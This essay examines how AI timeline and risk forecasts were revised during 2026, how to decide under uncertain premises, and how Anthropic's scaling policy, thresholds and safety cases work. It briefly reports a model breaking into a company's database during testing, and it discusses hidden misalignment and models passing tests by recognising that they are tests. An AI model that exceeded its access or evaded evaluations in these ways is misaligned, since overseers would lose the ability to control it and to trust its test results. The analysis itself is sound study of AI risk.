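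Newspapers reported the December 2025 forecasts as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several of these reports had compared an old most likely year with a new median. The two can be years apart. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and less in each later year, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. Some confusion was predictable, since *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had built its whole scenario around the most likely year and added a prominent note about the medians only in November.

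The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April 2026 revision. METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and that length kept growing quickly as new models came out. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

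The first change follows from measurements, but the second lowers the requirement itself. At a steady doubling every four months, cutting the requirement by two thirds brings the date forward by about six months, even if the trend has not changed. Kokotajlo may have been right to cut it, but he had not published a rule in advance for how good a model would have to be for him to do so.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, partly addresses this weakness. It acknowledges that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, and adds two other ways to predict when one will arrive, from companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo took some confidence from all three methods giving him nearly the same date, but they weren't fully independent, because he had chosen the main inputs to each.

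The August post also made the forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as technology allowed. Some authors had already been making this assumption, although the project's documents implied the opposite. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody slows down and no chance if somebody does. If there is a 30% chance that somebody slows down, the overall probability is 42%. A reader who compares the two kinds of forecast could mistake the difference for a revision.

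### A result the model had called unlikely

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. In the update, every author thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

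Part of the method was to run the old model many times and keep only the runs that matched the new speedup. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower growth than in a typical run that reached 1.7.

This treats the surprising result only as evidence about the world, when it should also count as evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 80% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and 20% confident in an alternative explanation that gave it a 30% chance. Before the result, they should have put a 3.2% chance on the model being right and the result occurring, and a 6% chance on the alternative being right and the result occurring. After the result, the alternative is nearly twice as likely as the model. Here, the alternative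 might be that Anthropic gained a one-time benefit from reasoning training and METR gave AI too much of the credit.

Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These don't rely on the full model, but many depend on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those sources would affect several extrapolations at once.

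The economist Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, found a gap in a later step of the argument in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but people who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. That step might require data from other fields that no amount of AI research can supply.

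Suppose you gave a superhuman AI researcher a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance of leading to superintelligence by then if it did. These invented numbers put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 at 10%. If METR's report raises the first number to 75%, the total becomes 30%. To reach 50%, you would also have to raise the second number to about 67%. An earlier arrival would justify raising the second number somewhat, because it would leave more of the year for that step, but the report contains no evidence that success in AI research carries over to other fields.

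### Patel's route around an old objection

Three days after the *AI 2027* team announced a change of mind, Dwarkesh Patel announced an even larger one. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he had given AGI a 60% chance by 2040. Early in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

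Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. According to Patel, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He had once asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models that knew so much weren't connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries. They now do so in mathematics. Patel had said in advance what he found missing, though he hadn't published a rule for how he would respond if it appeared.

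Toby Ord has pointed out that AI still shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof of an isolated conjecture may not help them much. An AI company wants training to work better and will adopt a trick nobody understands. Patel also cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

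Patel has kept much of his old argument. For a year and a half, he argued that models lack basic human abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. He inferred that AGI was far off, because automating each job would have to wait for those abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeats that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and notes that GPT-6 can't do his video editing. But he now thinks AI can do AI research without the missing abilities, and that the research will then supply them.

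The old objection was about the direct route from today's models to general ability. Patel has become more confident because he now believes a second route is open. The critic Cindy Wu pointed out that this route has its own weak point. Researchers must decide what to measure, and most of the work is turning a vague idea of intelligence into a score that a model can't cheat.

Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also helped run a study of pretraining progress since 2019, which found that better data explained more of it than better model designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. This supports the claim that AI could have automated much of the past progress,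 but it is weaker evidence that the same methods will teach a model the skills it still lacks.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, METR's report led many people to reconsider their dates, though many others remained sceptical.

### "Normal technology" after eighteen months

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out a very different view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant that people should not think of AI as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They also counted electricity and the internet as normal, so the word did not imply that AI was unimportant.

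In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* as a claim about the long chain of causes between better AI and its effects on society. They argued that AI affects society only after people deploy it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to shape the results. They thought this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system and a better design won't remove them. They rejected a fast takeoff but accepted that parts of their framework might eventually need revising.

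In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study the same bottlenecks. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and list progress towards recursive self-improvement first among the things they want to measure. In September 2025, self-improvement had been a hypothetical case in which the thesis could still hold. Their main premise and policy advice have changed much less. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they still recommend resilience, meaning the ability of institutions to absorb shocks and adapt.

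Kapoor and colleagues' argument is consistent. If a drug has to spend years in clinical trials, an AI that discovers it in a day instead of a month barely changes when patients get it. They also ask how regulators could make the trials faster, so they don't treat the bottleneck as permanent. The evidence on jobs and economic output has so far mostly supported their view. Todd found that forecasters who expected little effect by the end of 2026 were right.

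Kapoor and colleagues think AI does far better on tasks that are easy to check than on open-ended ones, and they will keep testing whether agents can carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the first agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept such papers, Kapoor and colleagues would have to revise their view of AI research, and Patel's argument would become stronger. But this test can't refute the premise about bottlenecks, because the group has already said that its thesis would hold even if AI could improve itself. The premise would fail if institutions changed much faster than the group expects, or if AI caused great harm before institutions had changed.

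The incidents of 2026 are a mild example of the second possibility. Mythos 5 broke into a company's database while its developers were still testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They could reply that connecting a system to the internet counts as deployment, but then there are fewer people between development and harm than their long chain suggests.

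### Did the arguments change to protect the conclusion?

If people keep replacing their premises but never change their conclusion, we may suspect that the premises weren't why they believed it. Adamczewski documented such a shift in the case for worrying about AI, and Ben Garfinkel, who also scrutinised the classic arguments, raised similar concerns in 2019.

Carlsmith replied in a footnote to his report. He saw some shifting "in some places", but for him and various people he knew, the basic argument was still that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were flawed, might have reasons to disempower humans. He had never considered a sudden jump essential. He also noted that Richard Ngo, who had made the same charge in 2019, had since changed his views.

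The reply shows that one can hold the core argument without the discarded premise, but not that discarding it should leave anyone's confidence unchanged. Suppose that in 2014 someone put the chance of a sudden jump at 50%, and the chance of catastrophe at 40% with a jump and 20% without one. Their total chance of catastrophe was 30%. If they later lower the chance of a jump to 10%, the total falls to 22%. To keep it at 30%, they would need a reason to raise the chance of catastrophe without a jump from 20% to 29%.

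There may be good reasons for this. Research on learned goals suggested a new way training could go wrong, even if progress was gradual. And people who had thought that a system would need hundreds of abilities to become dangerous, and that only a sudden leap could supply them, might have decided that a few were enough. But few people published numerical estimates of the risk in 2014, so we can't check whether they lowered their estimates before raising them again for new reasons.

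A field's arguments can also shift without anyone changing their mind. New members may bring their own reasons, and those who lose confidence may stop writing about the subject. Comparing a book by Bostrom with an essay by Christiano shows only that they argued differently. We would have to follow one person over time to establish that they protected a conclusion from the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be criticized in the same way, because they moved self-improvement from a minor point in their argument to the top of a research agenda and kept their conclusion. Their defence also resembles Carlsmith's. They say the core of their thesis is its account of cause and effect, not any particular prediction, and they call the thesis a "very weak claim". A weak claim is more likely to be true, but it rules out less and isn't enough to support strong policy advice. Carlsmith's basic thrust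 has the same limitation, because "might have reasons to disempower humans" is compatible with a risk of 1% or 90%.

### How to judge a revision

Evidence is a better test of an argument when the author named it in advance, because almost any result can seem to fit an existing view after the fact. A published forecast can be shown to be wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because the scenario contained dates and quantities. Todd similarly checked his own forecasts of March 2025 and found them too slow.

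A new premise also needs support apart from its usefulness in saving the conclusion. Langosco's experiment gave some support to the premise about learned goals. Turner later warned against applying his own theorem on power-seeking to trained systems, which weakened a premise that others were still using.

Confidence should then change by about as much as the calculation requires. Someone whose confidence doesn't change isn't necessarily stubborn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect a long wait for human-level AI because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it, rather than because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. High scores give these people little reason to expect human-level AI sooner. The table applies the three tests to the revisions above.

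| Revision | Was the evidence named in advance? | Does the new premise have its own support? | Did confidence move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written goals to learned goals | Partly, in Barnett's game | Yes, but mostly from simple systems | Few published numbers |
| Sudden jump to gradual progress | No | Mainly a general argument | Few published numbers |
| Karnofsky, 2012 to 2016 | No clear test | Yes, for the timing of AI | Yes, towards concern |
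| *AI 2027* authors, November 2026 | Yes, their model had put the chance of such a speedup below 4% | For AI research, but less for other fields | Yes, towards earlier dates |
| Patel, November 2026 | Partly | Yes, though the step from mathematics is disputed | Yes, towards earlier dates |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 to 2026 | For open-ended research, but not for bottlenecks | Yes, from slow economic effects | Little |

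*AI 2027* does well on the first test partly because it contains so many numbers. Someone who publishes no numbers can't fail the test as visibly, which is a reason not to think less of people who have to correct themselves.

Some current forecasts will soon be easy to check. Patel reports that in the debate of 27 November, Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For that year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

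Suppose a forecaster gives the explosion a 50% chance of happening in 2027 and another 10% in 2028, for a total of 60% by the end of 2028. If it doesn't happen in 2027, the chance for 2028 should be 10 out of the remaining 50, or 20%. A forecaster who still said 60% in January 2028 would need a new argument. Someone who had started with 8% for 2027 and 12% for 2028 should fall only from 20% to 13%.

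## How should decisions use an argument whose premises are uncertain?

Governments and companies have to decide whether to test, delay or ban AI systems before anyone knows which forecasts were right. One rule for such decisions compares expected losses. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of disaster that it removes, multiplied by the loss, exceeds its cost:

reduction in probability × loss > cost

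The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a thousandth of the world's population, so he means 0.1 percentage points. A relative reduction of 0.1% would save about 820,000 expected lives if the risk were 10%, and about 82,000 if it were 1%.

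### When the gap between 1% and 10% matters

Suppose we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, so the loss is $8,000 trillion. The table applies the rule to three precautions with invented costs and effects.

| Precaution | Share of the risk removed | Cost | Benefit if the risk is 1% | Benefit if the risk is 10% | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | 0.1% | $10 billion | $80 billion | $800 billion | 0.125% |
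| Long delay | 10% | $30 trillion | $8 trillion | $80 trillion | 3.75% |
| Permanent ban | 50% | $600 trillion | $40 trillion | $400 trillion | 15% |

The testing programme is worthwhile whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and the ban is not worthwhile at either level. Only the decision about the delay depends on which level is correct. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' median estimate from the 2022 tournament (0.38%) would make the same three choices as someone who accepted the AI experts' median estimate (3%).

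The rule uses the mean of the possible risks, not the median. More research is most valuable when the estimated risk is close to break-even. The result also depends on how we value the loss. If counting future generations makes the loss 1,000 times larger, the ban breaks even at a risk of 0.015%. Even the sceptics in the 2023 debate, who put the risk at 0.12%, would then have to support a ban, unless they also counted what those generations would lose from it.

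A precaution usually lowers the probability of one premise. Halving any one of Carlsmith's six credences halves his overall estimate, so it makes sense to start with the premise whose probability is easiest to reduce, even if another seems more alarming.

Some precautions against AI risk also protect against other dangers. Sebastian Benthall argues in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) that anyone who fears AI will help someone design a "supervirus" should want stronger public health institutions, and laws that deter people from making such a virus with or without AI. Better disease surveillance might be worth its cost because of natural pandemics alone, in which case nobody needs to estimate the risk from AI first.

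### The dispute over Hubinger's 10%

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

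The software engineer Jake Gold agreed that AI poses serious risks but wanted researchers to explain them without numbers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he argued that a probability from an expert implies evidence and a tested method. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has himself given estimates of 10% to 20%, called such figures a "wild guess".

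Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest version of this objection earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable model or a record of good judgment. Insurers can use past car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from the frequency of small ones. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar cases nor a reliable model, so they have to rely on their record.

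Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. It is less relevant to Hubinger's number. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 events and only one happens, the exaggeration is obvious. A forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance can't be tested this way, because there are no similar events.

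On the other side, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. A government also has to judge the risk even if it doesn't state a number. If it rejects the long delay in the table, it is acting as if the risk were below 3.75%, or as if the delay would work less well than supposed. The phrase "a serious risk" doesn't help it decide, because it could mean 1% or 10%.

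Part of the dispute is about how people interpret a stated probability. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that among AI researchers, "20%" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most people encounter probabilities in rain forecasts and surgery odds, and assume that an expert followed an established procedure. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that it was a guess. Valentine suggests that researchers say there are no good models, that their colleagues disagree, and that 20% is the number they would give if forced. He admits that these caveats are usually dropped when the number is quoted out of context. Hubinger's "I personally think" marked his number as a credence, but readers still couldn't tell how he had arrived at it.

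In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what estimates of P(doom) are for. The term is a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but didn't consider that people might get it from laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfect forecast of total demand, the company would not have known what to build. Similarly, a government that knows only that the overall probability of catastrophe is 10% doesn't know which premise to act on.

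Harford also describes a project that may provide some of the missing track record. Its AI forecasters predict AI disasters of many sizes, starting with those that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters. The forecasters put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Accurate forecasts of smaller disasters would be some evidence for these figures, though a takeover might have quite different causes.

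Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to basing public policy on forecasts. They think a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification they could accept, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Hubinger's credence may therefore be a fair basis for choosing his own work but a poor basis for a law.

### Acting when a capability appears

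People who disagree about how likely a premise is to be true can still agree on an if-then commitment. Such a commitment, made by a developer or written into law, specifies a capability and the safeguard required if an AI system has it. Suppose two managers consider a promise to spend $50 million on safeguards if a model can help people make biological weapons. One thinks there is a 5% chance of such a model within two years, which gives the promise an expected cost of $2.5 million. The other thinks the chance is 80%, which gives it an expected cost of $40 million. Both can accept the promise if they agree that the safeguards would be worth $50 million once such a model existed.

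Under the commitment, the managers rely on a test of one premise instead of a forecast. They still have to agree on what should follow if the premise is true, and timing still matters if a safeguard takes two years to build.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example of such a framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

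After testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (September 2026) that the model had this capability, which it calls CB-1. The policy therefore called for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), security controls, and rewards for people who find ways round the safeguards. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. It limited Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations.

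A higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting threats. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model.

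Somebody had to decide that CB-1 was the right place for a threshold and that these safeguards were enough. Those decisions depend on at least a rough idea of the expected loss, but nobody had to estimate the probability of extinction.

### Thresholds that are vague, missed or rewritten

It is harder to tell whether a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that progress will accelerate further. METR estimated that Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled, and the cause was also in dispute.

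Anthropic changed the wording of this threshold twice in five months. The February 2026 version left unclear whether it meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace. The difference is large by Cotra's estimate, which is that doubling the pace requires a roughly tenfold increase in the productivity of research labour. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if the overall pace stayed constant or slowed, even if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

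On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had written a day earlier that it did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met it. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

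Including expectations in a threshold lets a company prepare early, but it brings back the forecasting that if-then commitments were meant to avoid. Outsiders also can't test an expectation, and the consequences are unclear. The policy requires an outside review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but Anthropic's announcement didn't identify any current model that does.

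Developers can respond to a vague threshold by acting before they are sure a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The expected-loss rule supports acting early when the safeguard costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. If there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and a missing safeguard would then cause an expected loss of $100 million, any fully effective safeguard that costs less than $20 million is worth using.

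Anthropic has also failed to meet some of its own requirements. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Such omissions can make a model seem to fall short of a threshold it has crossed, though Anthropic judged the risk to be low. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the short deadline had led to rushed work. That may be right, but a developer isn't tightly bound by a rule that it can relax after breaking it.

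Some revisions are reasonable because the original threshold was a guess. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had first chosen didn't justify those safeguards, and made that level a trigger for further tests instead.

The largest change came in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that the world could become less safe if it paused while careless rivals continued. Under the expected-loss rule, a pause isn't worth taking if it removes 0.2 percentage points of risk from one company's models but adds 0.3 points by putting a more dangerous competitor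 in the lead. But every company can make this argument, even if they would all be safer pausing together.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying an AI system that crosses the research threshold in two situations. If the company has a clear lead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it must delay until its own are as good. The policy doesn't require a delay when a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. Competition of this kind makes Carlsmith's fourth premise plausible, so the policy leaves a delay optional in the situation where his argument suggests it is most needed.

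*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about such limits is better than retaining promises nobody will follow. It adds that the overall effect will depend partly on how other companies react. Eleven have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

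### Safety cases

Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a system is safe, instead of a fixed list of safeguards for each future level of capability. Engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. It starts with a claim, for example that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting, and divides it into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

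Doubt about a premise lowers Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, but in a safety case it lowers confidence in safety. If a safety case depends on ten claims, each 95% likely given the earlier ones, the case is only 60% likely to hold. For the case to be 99.9% likely to hold, each claim would need to be about 99.99% likely. People's reluctance to give very high probabilities would therefore make a system look less safe than it is.

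A safety case can fail without a disaster following. The bypassing term applies here too, with safety as the conclusion. If there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten claims is false, and a 2% chance of catastrophe in that event, the failures contribute 0.8 percentage points of risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure as a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company doesn't know about. Another is that if such misalignment exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. A catastrophe by this route requires both misalignment and a failure to contain it, so multiplying the two probabilities lowers the estimated risk. If "very unlikely" means 3% and "somewhat likely" means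 60%, the risk is 40% of 3%, or 1.2%. The report also claims that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Multiplication doesn't reduce the risk from this claim being false, because there may then be a route to catastrophe that none of the other claims cover.

Anthropic supports its judgement of "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, including that its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make hidden misalignment unlikely. Weaker evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion if each piece is independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and each of two tests would catch a misaligned model 70% of the time, without ever raising a false alarm. One clean result lowers the chance to 7%, and a second lowers it to about 2%. But if the model passes both tests for the same reason, such as recognising that they are tests, the chance stays at 7% after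 the second result. Anthropic lists this awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped to improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts who gave probabilities for the most basic claims, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. A reproducible estimate can still be wrong, especially if all the models make the same mistakes.

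Verbal estimates avoid false precision but make changes hard to interpret. After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty, and later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its policy requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outsiders can't check that comparison unless they know whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.
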